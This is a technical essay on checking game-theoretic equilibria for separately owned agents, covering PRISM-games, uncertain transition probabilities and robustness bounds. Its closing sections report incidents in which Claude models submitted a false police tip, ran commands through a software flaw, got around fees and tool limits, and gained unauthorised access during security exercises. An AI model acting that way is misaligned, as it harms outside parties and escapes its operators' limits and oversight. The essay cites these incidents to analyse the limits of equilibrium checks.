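Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total in every one-shot game does not always give the highest total for the whole game. Suppose a procurement agent can either sign a contract worth 2 to itself and 100 to the sales agent, or start a trial period. In the trial, both agents pick a data format at the same time. Each gets 3 if both pick the new format, 1 if both pick the old one, and nothing if they differ.

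Both formats are equilibria of the trial. Backward induction keeps the new format because its total of 6 is higher. The procurement agent then chooses the trial over the contract, since 3 is more than 2, and the whole game also has a total of 6. If the agents would settle on the old format, the trial would be worth only 1 to the procurement agent, so it would sign the contract, for a total of 102. This profile is also subgame-perfect. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the total from backward induction an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest equilibrium total.

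Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue that their computed profile maximises the total because the tool picks a best equilibrium in each one-shot game. In this example, the argument fails at the start of the game. The contract is attractive only if the trial would go badly, so no profile has the highest equilibrium total both at the start and in the trial.

A "yes" to a query with a deadline is still reliable, because the tool has constructed an equilibrium that reaches the bound, but a "no" means only that the equilibrium the tool selected falls short. An operator who got "no" for a total of 100 in the contract game would be wrong to conclude that no equilibrium reaches that total.

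To avoid this error, the tool would have to carry back the whole set of possible equilibrium payoffs from each state instead of a single pair. Henzinger and Thejaswini do something similar in their exponential-time approximate algorithm. At each stage, they use small cubes to cover all the attainable combinations of payoffs from following and from deviating, so they don't commit to one continuation too early.

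### Objectives without a deadline

For objectives with no last step to work backwards from, such as "reach the goal eventually", the tool uses value iteration. It solves the game with one step remaining, then with two, and so on, until the values almost stop changing.

The values may never converge as the number of steps grows. In a counterexample from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two players alternate, and each can stop the game or pass the move to the other. The player who stops gets 1/4 and the other gets 3/4, so each wants the other to stop. With one step left, the player to move has to stop, because neither player gets anything if the steps run out. With two steps left, the player to move passes, and the other has to stop. With three, passing no longer helps, because the other player will pass the move back and the first player will then have to stop. The first player's value therefore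 switches between 1/4 and 3/4 each time a step is added.

To exclude such cases, the tool accepts equilibrium queries without a deadline only for a kind of stopping game, in which each objective is eventually decided with probability 1 whatever the players do. The alternating game fails this condition because both players could pass forever. A standard graph algorithm can check the condition before the main computation starts. Zero-sum queries need a comparable restriction only when some rewards are negative.

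#### Why the guarantee is approximate

Kwiatkowska and colleagues guarantee only a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for these objectives, partly because they did not know whether exact equilibria always exist. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues still describe existence as an open problem. Rajasekaran and Vardi do too, but Henzinger and Thejaswini write that equilibria "are known to exist in stochastic games".

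The disagreement disappears for stopping games, the subject of Henzinger and Thejaswini's own results, in which play is certain to end under every strategy profile. The fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem requires that a small change in the players' probabilities change their payoffs only slightly. This can fail without the stopping condition. A player who leaves a state with any positive probability per step, however small, will eventually leave, but with probability 0 the player stays forever, and the payoff may jump. Stopping games have no such jump, so the argument gives an exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies, provided that the state records which objectives are already decided. Equilibria therefore exist for the games that PRISM-games accepts, but the general question of existence still appears to be open.

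The approximation is needed anyway, because value iteration stops after finitely many rounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that for every ε there is a number of rounds after which the computed profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, but they give no way to tell when the computation has reached that number. The tool stops when the relative change between rounds is small, but a small change does not bound the remaining error.

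The error can be large even with a single state and no choices. Suppose each step reaches the goal with probability one in ten million and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1. A computation that stops when the relative change falls below one in a million ends after about 950,000 rounds and returns roughly 0.09. Methods that compute a lower and an upper bound together avoid this error, and they existed for Markov decision processes and turn-based games by 2020. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) addresses the problem for concurrent games.

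Once the tool has computed a profile, however, one can measure its deviation gain directly, as with any given profile. Kwiatkowska and colleagues did this for the equilibria without a deadline in their case studies and found a gain of 0 every time.

### Two robots crossing a grid

Their robot example shows how different the zero-sum and equilibrium answers can be. Two robots start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, and each robot's goal is the corner where the other started. In each step, both move towards their goals horizontally, vertically or diagonally. With probability 0.25, obstacles push a robot in a direction next to the one it chose. The robots crash if they enter the same cell.

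| Grid | Success robot 1 can guarantee | Success of each robot in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

The middle column assumes that robot 2 gives up its own goal and tries only to cause a crash. Larger grids give robot 1 more room to avoid one. In the equilibrium, each robot pursues its own goal, and with no deadline both can take as long as they need to keep apart. On grids of size 4 and above, both are then certain to reach their goals.

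If robot 2 belongs to another company, both figures may differ from what actually happens. The guarantee holds whatever robot 2 does, even if it malfunctions, but is probably too pessimistic if robot 2 has its own deliveries to make. The equilibrium value depends on robot 2 following its equilibrium strategy exactly.

A deadline makes coordination harder. If it leaves only enough time for the direct route, both robots take the diagonal, and on a grid with an odd side length they have a high chance of meeting in the middle. With slightly more time, a robot can also take a detour, and it does better to choose whichever of the two routes the other robot doesn't take. In equilibrium, one robot therefore takes the diagonal and the other takes the detour, with different probabilities of success. The robots are otherwise identical, so swapping their routes gives another equilibrium, and their owners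 would have to agree on which robot takes the detour.

### How large a game the tool could handle

Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the tool's performance in 2020 on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. The largest model, of three users of the slotted ALOHA protocol, had over 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions. In this protocol, users who fail to send wait for a random number of time slots before trying again. The tool took about 47 minutes to answer an equilibrium query on this model. But this was an easy case, because the users spend most of their time waiting and have nothing to decide in most states.

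The robots have more than one action to choose from in almost every state before they arrive. The next table shows how long the tool took to compute the expected number of steps to the goal, for one robot facing an opponent that tries to delay it and for two robots in equilibrium.

| Grid | States | Zero-sum query | Equilibrium query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 226 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 4.5 s | 11 s |
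| 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 25 s | 230 s |
| 16 × 16 | 65,026 | 104 s | 3,284 s |

From the third row to the fourth, the number of states roughly triples, while the equilibrium query takes 14 times as long. For models with choices in almost every state, the model checker could handle at most hundreds of thousands of states within two hours for zero-sum queries, and tens of thousands for equilibrium queries.

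Each robot in these models has at most three actions. More actions make every one-shot game harder to solve, because the solver may have to consider every combination of the players' supports. A player's support is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, so two players with 16 actions each have (2¹⁶ − 1)², or over 4.2 billion, pairs of supports. In tests on standard families of games, the faster of two solvers took about 0.05 seconds with four actions per player but between 9 and 40 minutes with 16. At nine minutes per game, a single pass over 10,000 states with 16 actions per player would take about two months.

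Running time also depends on the number of equilibria, since the tool has to find them all. One test game with only 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria and took the solver an hour and three quarters.

### More than two sides

The original equilibrium queries divide the players into two coalitions, each acting as a single player with one objective. With three separately owned agents, the query must therefore assume that two of them act as one, even though their owners may not intend this. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues removed this restriction later in 2020 in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*.

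The one-shot games then need a different method. With one opponent, the expected payoff of each action is linear in the opponent's probabilities, but with two it contains products of their probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. The tool therefore goes through the combinations of supports one at a time. It runs the solver Z3 for up to 20 milliseconds to try to rule out each combination, and passes the rest to Ipopt, a program for nonlinear optimisation.

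Five players with three actions each have 16,807 combinations of supports. In one such game, Z3 could not rule out 10,207 of them, and the whole computation took 83 minutes. The tool could handle large models when the one-shot games were easier. It verified the largest, which had four players and almost 1.5 million states, in under 15 minutes.

With three sides, the algorithm also has to keep a player that has finished in the game and record which players have finished, because that player's actions may help one of the remaining players and harm the other. This conflict doesn't arise with two sides, where a finished player can help the only one remaining.

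Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the method to a protocol in which three agents each hold a share of a secret. In each round every agent flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, and an agent with heads is supposed to send its share to the others. In their example an agent gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. Earlier theory predicted that a self-interested agent gains by withholding its share only if

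$$\frac{2\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}>1,$$

which means α > 0.5. The computed equilibria switch from honesty to cheating at the same point. If one of the other agents is faulty and misbehaves with probability 0.2, cheating already pays above α = 0.4. A designer can use such results to choose a coin that leaves the agents no reason to cheat.

### Equilibria with a shared signal

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a joint action from a known distribution and sends each player only its own action as an instruction. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying its instruction while the others obey theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws each player's action independently.

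In their 2022 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cars at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3, which can pass together safely. A car gets a payoff of 5 if it passes safely and −5 if it yields, but if all three yield, each gets −10. A car that crashes gets between −1,000 and −100. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, car 2 always yields and the payoffs are 5, −5 and 5.

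The overview also considers a fairness criterion, which picks the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium it picks, all three cars yield most of the time and get payoffs between −9.2 and −10. A traffic light does much better by letting cars 1 and 3 go with probability one half and car 2 go otherwise, which gives each car an expected payoff of 0. No car gains by disobeying alone, because driving on red causes a crash and stopping on green wastes its turn.

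Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and the conditions on them are linear, so a linear program can find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For two players with 16 actions each, the program has 256 variables and 737 constraints, and there is no need to check the 4.2 billion pairs of supports. The number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of players.

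A platform operator could send such signals itself, and would then not have to hope that separately owned agents settle on the same equilibrium. However, the stability guarantee would no longer apply if the signal failed or the agents stopped trusting it.

### What holds in some equilibrium or in all of them

PRISM-games answers an equilibrium query for the equilibrium it selects. Rational verification checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium (E-Nash) or in all of them (A-Nash). In the channel game, "both messages get through with certainty" holds in profile A but fails in the equilibrium where each user sends with probability one half, so the answer is yes for E-Nash and no for A-Nash. An operator who knows only that the highest total is 2 would not know that the property fails in another equilibrium.

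A-Nash, whether a property holds in all Nash equilibria, is the more useful question when nobody can choose which equilibrium the agents will reach. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention EVE, a tool for concurrent games without chance that can verify whether a temporal-logic property holds in some or all Nash equilibria.

Chance makes the problem much harder. Researchers proved at AAMAS 2024, a conference on multi-agent systems, that rational verification is undecidable in general when each player maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic goal. It is also undecidable whether a game has an equilibrium with payoffs within chosen bounds, and Henzinger and Thejaswini list the restrictions that researchers have tried for this related question. It remains undecidable if only the players are forbidden to randomise, or if chance is removed only from the environment. Imposing both restrictions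 makes it decidable in polynomial space, but leaves no randomness in the game. Limiting the players to memoryless strategies also makes it decidable, but Henzinger and Thejaswini point out that a robot would then have to behave the same way every time it returned to a location.

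## When the model's probabilities are uncertain

The checks so far treat every transition probability as exact, but modelers usually estimate these numbers from data or guess them. If the model uses 0.4 as the probability that simultaneous transmissions succeed and the true value is 0.3, a profile can be an equilibrium of the model even though a user could gain by deviating on the real channel.

### How far a small error can spread

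The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the game lasts H steps, that every player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1, and that for every state and joint action, the model's distribution over next states is within distance d of the real one.

Take any profile and compare the histories it produces in the model with those it produces in reality. The two distributions over histories start out identical. After the same history, the players choose actions with the same probabilities, so only the transitions can drive the distributions apart. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap between such distributions. After H steps the overlap is at least (1 − d)ᴴ. Writing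 u* for real expected payoffs and u for those in the model, this gives

$$|u_i^*(\sigma)-u_i(\sigma)|\;\le\;1-(1-d)^H\;\le\;Hd$$

A deviation gain is the difference between two such payoffs, and both can be wrong. If the model certifies that no deviation gains more than ε, then for every deviation σ′ᵢ

$$u_i^*(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')-u_i^*(\sigma)\;\le\;\big(u_i(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')+Hd\big)-\big(u_i(\sigma)-Hd\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon+2Hd$$

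A certified ε-equilibrium is therefore only guaranteed to be an (ε + 2Hd)-equilibrium of the real system. The same bound holds after every history, since fewer steps remain. With H = 20 steps and d = 0.01, the error term is 0.4. The more exact expression 2(1 − 0.99²⁰) gives 0.364, which still means that an agent could raise its chance of success from 30% to 66% by deviating.

This figure cannot be improved without further information about the game. Suppose a player chooses between two procedures of 20 steps each. Each step of the first procedure has a 1% chance of immediate success in the model, but a 1% chance of immediate failure in reality. Each step of the second has a 1% chance of immediate failure in the model, but a 1% chance of immediate success in reality. A run that is still undecided after 20 steps is worth 0 in the first procedure and about 0.223 in the second. In the model both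 procedures are worth 0.182, so a player who follows the first has no reason to switch. In reality the first is worth 0 and the second 0.364.

For discounted games, the older form of the bound is much looser than necessary. It adds an error of d at every step, even for runs that have already diverged from the true game, so the total probability of error can exceed 1. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the older bound on the error in one expected payoff is γd/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. For the same values, Lobel and Parr's bound, which they prove is the best possible, is about 0.50.

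Any further improvement has to use the structure of the particular game. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) bounds the added gain for discounted games in terms of how much a player's value varies between states. The same idea works for a fixed horizon. An error of d at one step can change an expected value by at most d times the gap between the values of the best and worst possible next states. A checker has already computed these values, both for following the profile and for deviating optimally. If the gap never exceeds 0.1, the 0.4 in the example falls to 0.04.

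Obtaining a small d requires a lot of data. Estimating a single probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 observations of the same joint action in the same state. The bound requires this accuracy for every joint action in every state, including states that only a deviating player would reach, and records of ordinary play contain few observations of those. Subramanian and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a simulator that can produce samples for any state and joint action. A platform operator with only a log of past trades cannot sample negotiations that never took place.

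### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Using a single d means treating every part of the model as equally uncertain. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Angel He and David Parker at Oxford, instead gives each transition probability its own lower and upper bounds. A robust concurrent stochastic game replaces the single transition function with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. In the special case of an interval game, these bounds define 𝒫.

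A robust ε-equilibrium is a profile that remains a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium whichever transition function in 𝒫 is the real one:

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,g_i(\sigma\mid s;P)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every state } s$$

Here gᵢ(σ | s; P) is player i's deviation gain from state s when the probabilities are P. The players choose σ once, without knowing P. But each comparison uses the same P for following σ and for deviating from it, because both would happen in the same real system.

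For zero-sum queries, the uncertainty is easy to handle. He and Parker add a player called nature, which chooses the probabilities and sides with the opponent. For each joint action, nature picks the distribution over next states with the lowest expected value. To find it, nature gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper bounds. For example, if three next states are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, with intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6], the lower bounds add up to 0.6, leaving 0.4 to assign. The worst state gets 0.2 and the middle one gets 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the expected value is 0.5.

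### Nature as a third player

When the two players have separate objectives, it is less clear whom nature should oppose. He and Parker have nature minimise the sum of the players' payoffs, which turns the interval game into an ordinary three-player game. Each original step becomes two. The players first choose a joint action a in state s, which moves the game to an intermediate state (s, a), where nature chooses the distribution over next states. Nature needs only finitely many options, the corner points of the set of distributions the intervals allow, because a quantity linear in the probabilities always reaches its minimum at a corner.

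The tool applies the greedy rule to the sum of the two players' values, puts the resulting probabilities into a one-shot game between the original players, and enumerates that game's equilibria as PRISM-games normally does, so it does not have to build the larger game.

Every robust equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium of the three-player game, but some equilibria of that game are not robust. Nature picks the probabilities that minimize the players' total payoff, and a player may gain more by deviating under other probabilities. In He and Parker's counterexample, both players choose action B and receive 2p and 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The total is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the players get 0.4 and 0.8. Neither player deviates, because player 1 would get 0.2 and player 2 would get 0.7. But if p is 0.4, player 2 gets only 0.6 from B and gains 0.1 by switching.

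The method therefore filters the candidates. For each player, it builds an interval Markov decision process in which the other player's strategy is fixed and nature now chooses the probabilities to favour the deviator. It discards the profile if the value of this process exceeds ε. The paper's extended version defines the reward in this process as the difference in immediate reward between deviating and following the profile. In a one-shot game that difference is the gain from deviating, but over several steps it can miss gains that arrive later. Suppose a player chooses between two routes. Neither choice gives an immediate reward, but one route leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. A player who takes the worse route could gain 1 by switching, yet the difference in immediate reward is 0 in every state.

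A simpler, conservative test computes two payoffs for each player: the highest the player could get by deviating under any P, and the lowest the player could get by following the profile under any P. Both are standard calculations for interval models. If the two payoffs differ by at most ε for every player and starting state, the profile is a robust ε-equilibrium. The test never accepts a profile that isn't one, but it may reject a profile that is, because it allows the two payoffs to come from different transition functions.

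### Running times with and without intervals

He and Parker added interval games to PRISM-games and tested them on the tool's existing benchmarks, replacing nearly every uncertain probability p with the interval p ± 0.01. For the ALOHA protocol, they used ± 1/257. They ran the tests on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory and set a two-hour time limit.

Zero-sum queries took at most about twice as long with interval probabilities as with exact ones. On the largest model that finished, an ALOHA game with over 2.2 million states, the interval version was faster, at 4,261 seconds against 4,670, because value iteration needed fewer rounds.

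Equilibrium queries slowed down far more. In the robot rows below, each robot's payoff is its probability of reaching its goal without crashing, within a number of steps equal to the grid's width.

| Game | States | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Total payoff, exact | Total payoff, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 | 226 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Robots, 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 55 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
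| Robots, 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| ALOHA with a deadline | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 3,306 s | 1.97 | 1.97 |

Using intervals made the query about 340 times slower on the 12 × 12 grid. The ALOHA model is much larger, but its users again have little to decide. Like the original equilibrium queries, He and Parker's interval method covers only two players or two coalitions.

The payoff columns show that the extra computation gives a tighter bound. Even if each move had only two uncertain outcomes, so that d = 0.01, the general bound would allow the robots' total to shift by 0.24 over 12 steps. The worst case that the tool computed is only 0.09 below the exact total, because the calculation takes into account where errors can lower the total.

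### A game with no robust equilibrium

Even if every game in 𝒫 has an equilibrium, there may be no single profile that is an equilibrium in all of them. This can happen in the last step of the channel example if user 2 also has a backup connection. User 1 sends, and user 2 can either send too, in which case each message gets through with probability q, or use the backup, which succeeds with probability 0.35. The operator knows only that q is between 0.3 and 0.5.

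User 2 should send if q is above 0.35 and use the backup if q is below 0.35. No choice is best for every q, and randomising does not help, because a mixture is best only when q is exactly 0.35. User 1's best choice does not depend on q, since waiting in the last step would give it 0.

The best that user 2 can do is limit its possible loss. Suppose it sends with probability x. Compared with the best choice for the real q, it loses (1 − x)(q − 0.35) when sending is better and x(0.35 − q) when the backup is better. Both losses are largest at the ends of the interval:

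| User 2's strategy | Loss if q = 0.3 | Loss if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always use the backup | 0 | 0.15 |
| Send with probability 0.75 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

Raising x increases the first loss and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving 0.05x = 0.15(1 − x) gives x = 0.75 and a loss of 0.0375. The smallest ε for which a robust ε-equilibrium exists is therefore 0.0375.

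He and Parker's algorithm, as they describe it, would not find this mixture. The total payoff is 2q if both users send, so nature picks q = 0.3. The one-shot game then has a single equilibrium, in which user 2 uses the backup. The filter rejects it because user 2 could gain 0.15 if q were 0.5, and no candidate remains, since the mixture is not an exact equilibrium at q = 0.3. A robust equilibrium may therefore exist for a small positive ε even when the tool reports that it found none. In one benchmark, where two robots each minimise the expected number of steps to their goal, He and Parker report no robust equilibrium with intervals of ± 0.01.

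#### A weaker definition that guarantees existence

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) uses a different definition of robust equilibrium, common in reinforcement learning. Each player judges a strategy by its payoff under the worst transition function for that player, and the profile is an equilibrium if no player can improve their own worst-case payoff by deviating alone. They prove that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions on the uncertainty. In the backup example, sending guarantees user 2 0.3 and the backup guarantees 0.35, so user 2 uses the backup and the profile is an equilibrium under this definition.

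The two definitions suit different owners. An owner who never learns q and cares only about the worst case will stay with the backup, but one who watches the channel for a month and finds that q is 0.5 will switch and gain 0.15. An operator who wants the agents to keep their policies after their owners have seen real results needs the stricter condition, or at least its ε version.

Under the definition above, the backup example contradicts He and Parker's statement that in zero-sum games their robust equilibria coincide with the strategies that give the best worst-case guarantee. If user 1's only aim is for user 2 to fail, the game is zero-sum and the backup gives user 2 its best guarantee, but it is the wrong choice when q = 0.5. The guaranteed value of 0.35 is correct, but user 2 can still have a reason to switch.

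McMahan and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium under the weaker definition is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary one-shot game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. This holds even for zero-sum games with one step if the rewards are uncertain, or with two steps if only the transitions are uncertain. The players may guard against different models, so the payoffs they plan for no longer add up to zero.

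### What the intervals leave out

A robust check covers only the transition functions in 𝒫, so if the intervals come from data, all of them must contain the real probabilities. A game with 1,000 states and nine joint actions in each has 9,000 distributions to estimate. If each estimate has a 5% chance of missing the truth, about 450 of them will. To be 95% sure that none misses, a modeller can limit each estimate's chance of missing to 0.05/9,000, or one in 180,000, but this requires wider intervals.

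He and Parker also require every interval to have a lower bound above zero, unless the transition is impossible. This ensures that the same transitions are possible in every model, which their algorithms rely on. But a modeller who is unsure whether an event can happen, such as a platform outage during a negotiation, cannot give it the interval from 0 to 0.01, and must either exclude it or give it a lower bound above zero. The general bound does allow for such events. If events outside the model have a total probability of at most d per step, they count as part of the error, and the 2Hd term covers them however bad their consequences, as long as payoffs stay between 0 and 1. Neither method covers an action that the model lacks, because the check never considers deviations that use it.

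Modellers also merge states, for instance by rounding a price or a position to a grid. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) proves that, under certain continuity conditions, an equilibrium of the finite model can be extended to an approximate equilibrium of the original continuous game. The approximation improves as the grid gets finer. A rule that changes abruptly at a threshold, such as a discount for orders above 1,000 units, can violate such conditions.

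Finally, nature chooses separately for each state and joint action, and in games with a deadline it can choose again at every step, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose user 2's message goes out on band A or band B with equal probability, and succeeds with probability q on A and 0.8 − q on B, where q again lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The message then succeeds with probability 0.4 overall for every q, so switching to a backup that succeeds with probability 0.42 would gain only 0.02. In the interval model, both bands have the interval [0.3, 0.5], so nature can set both to 0.3, and the apparent gain is 0.12.

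Errors of this kind make the check too strict, but it remains sound. The interval model contains every linked combination along with many impossible ones, so a profile that passes is stable for all the real possibilities. When a profile fails, the operator must check whether any single value of q could produce the gain. McMahan and colleagues allow errors within one state to depend on each other across joint actions, which removes some of the impossible combinations. This would not help with the two bands if the model represents them as separate states. He and Parker note that uncertainty sets without independence between states often make the computation intractable, even with a single agent.

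## What a passed check says about deployed agents

Suppose the platform operator's model of the weekly trading game is finite and correct, the automata in the profile match the two deployed agents exactly, and the profile has passed the check. The operator could take this result to mean that neither owner can raise its payoff by retraining or replacing its agent while the other agent stays the same (the stability reading). The operator could also take it to mean that the agents will behave as the profile describes because each does best that way (the prediction reading).

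By the definition of equilibrium, a passed check means that no owner can gain by changing only their own agent, provided that the model contains the owners' real payoffs and every action an agent can take. Using the equilibrium to predict behaviour requires further assumptions. If the strategy profile describes the deployed agents, the operator already knows how they will behave, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium. If a tool such as PRISM-games computed the profile from the game alone, it predicts behaviour only for agents that pursue the modelled payoffs, can find best responses, and expect each other to play the same equilibrium.

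Language-model agents do not always have that skill. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model in their 2025 tests, o4-mini, was right 84% to 88% of the time, depending on how many informative names they removed from the code. Newer models probably do better, but this was an easy version of the problem, since real opponents rarely reveal their code and few always cooperate.

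### Whose payoff the model contains

A trained agent has at least three candidate payoffs: what its owner wants, the reward used in training, and what the agent actually pursues. Suppose an owner wants to buy cheaply but rewards its procurement agent in training for the percentage discount from the list price, because that is easy to measure. The sales agent offers two equivalent products, one listed at 100 with 20% off and the other at 150 with 40% off. The procurement agent takes the bigger discount and pays 90 instead of 80.

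If the model uses the discount as the payoff, the procurement agent has no profitable deviation. If it uses the owner's costs, the same policy has a deviation gain of 10, and an owner who reads the invoices will replace the agent. A passed check can therefore be read as a sign of stability only if the payoff reflects the owner's real interest. The training reward is still useful for predicting where further training will push the policy.

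The agent's actual goal matters most in situations nobody anticipated, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If the payoff were 1 for completing an example task, this run would have counted as a success.

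### Actions the model leaves out

Giving player i an extra action can raise the best payoff from deviating but never lower it, while the payoff from following the profile stays the same. If the model omits some of player i's actions, the computed gain is therefore only a lower bound on the real gain. Omitting other players' actions does not affect player i's gain, as long as those players' fixed policies never use the omitted actions. Subgame perfection is more sensitive to omissions, because a missing action can lead to histories for which the model defines no behaviour.

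The bound is harmless when a player already gets the highest possible payoff, as both users do in profile A of the channel game. But suppose a procurement agent can either buy market data worth 8 to its owner for a fee of 5, or do without. Buying yields 3 and doing without yields 0, so buying passes the check. If the agent can also get the data without paying, the real gain from deviating is 5. The owner might still not want this, since a 50% chance of a penalty of 20 would lower the expected payoff from 8 to −2. The verdict therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on the list of actions.

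Deployed models do find such actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. A game model in which a blocked agent can only stop or try again would leave out these actions.

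A list of prohibitions has the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions in the police case prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Unless the platform technically enforces its limits, the modeller has to include what an agent could do as well as what it is supposed to do.

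Sometimes the environment differs from its description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which internet access was deliberate and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

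Anthropic found that the models in the four incidents kept to the exercises they had been given and, in some cases, tried to stop the task. A modeller could therefore have written down the right objective and still failed to predict what they did. When Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

These were tests of single agents, often with safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. That rarity is more reassuring about how the agents will behave without further training than about stability, because an owner who learns that a forbidden action benefits them can train an agent to take it every time.

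### Opponents that change later

The check fixes the other players' strategies, but their actions can still change in response to a deviation. A strategy can therefore punish a deviation, and the deviation gain includes the effect of that punishment. For example, in the games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code before play begins. The profile is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing its program while the others keep theirs. A fixed program can still respond to the replacement because it reads the new code.

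The check does not cover what happens if an owner responds by changing its agent. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, for example, a language model writes a new program for each of ten successive games, after seeing the program its opponent used in the previous one.

An owner can gain by leaving an equilibrium if other owners respond by changing their own agents. Suppose two owners' agents exchange data once a week, and each owner gets 1 if both agents use an old format, 3 if both use a new one, and 0 if the formats differ. Always using the old format is an equilibrium, because an owner who switches alone loses 1 per week. But if the other owner notices after four weeks and follows, the first owner loses 4 and then gains 96 over the remaining 48 weeks of the year, so a patient owner would switch even though the agents passed the check.

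The reverse can also happen, when a deviation looks profitable against today's policies but a rival quickly retrains its agent and cancels the gain. To cover either case, a modeller would have to include the owners' updates in the game and each agent's current policy in the state.

### Errors, outages and compromised agents

If a modeller knows how often a connection fails, the failure belongs in the transition probabilities. The histories that follow a failure then occur under the profile, so even the Nash condition covers them, although it gives little weight to rare ones. Subgame perfection, a stricter condition, matters most for departures that the model does not predict, such as a software bug or a manual override. If the profile is subgame perfect, no player has a reason to abandon its strategy after a single such error, as long as the others return to the profile.

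Subgame perfection gives little protection against lasting compromise, because a compromised agent does not return to its equilibrium strategy. The other agents' strategies are best responses to that strategy, and they may be very bad responses to an attacker who controls the agent for the rest of the game.

A passed check also does not ensure good results after a brief error. Suppose that user 1's transmitter fails to send in the first step of the channel game, so neither user has sent when step 2 begins. Under profile A, which is subgame-perfect, both users then send and each succeeds with probability 0.4. Under profile C, which is not subgame-perfect, user 1 sends alone and succeeds with certainty, while user 2 gets nothing. The expected number of delivered messages is 0.8 under A and 1 under C, although user 2's owner would want to change C.

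Punishments can make errors much worse. Brenguier (2013, *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*) objects that equilibrium strategies may punish a deviating user without regard for anyone else, so one faulty device can block a whole protocol. Suppose agents cooperate until they see a violation and then never cooperate again. If each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, cooperation is more likely than not to have ended by round 69.

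Brenguier's remedy is a second condition called immunity. A profile is (t, r)-immune if, whenever t players change their strategies in any way, no other player's payoff falls by more than r. Unlike an equilibrium condition, immunity makes no assumption about what the deviating players want, so it covers faulty and compromised agents as well as selfish ones.

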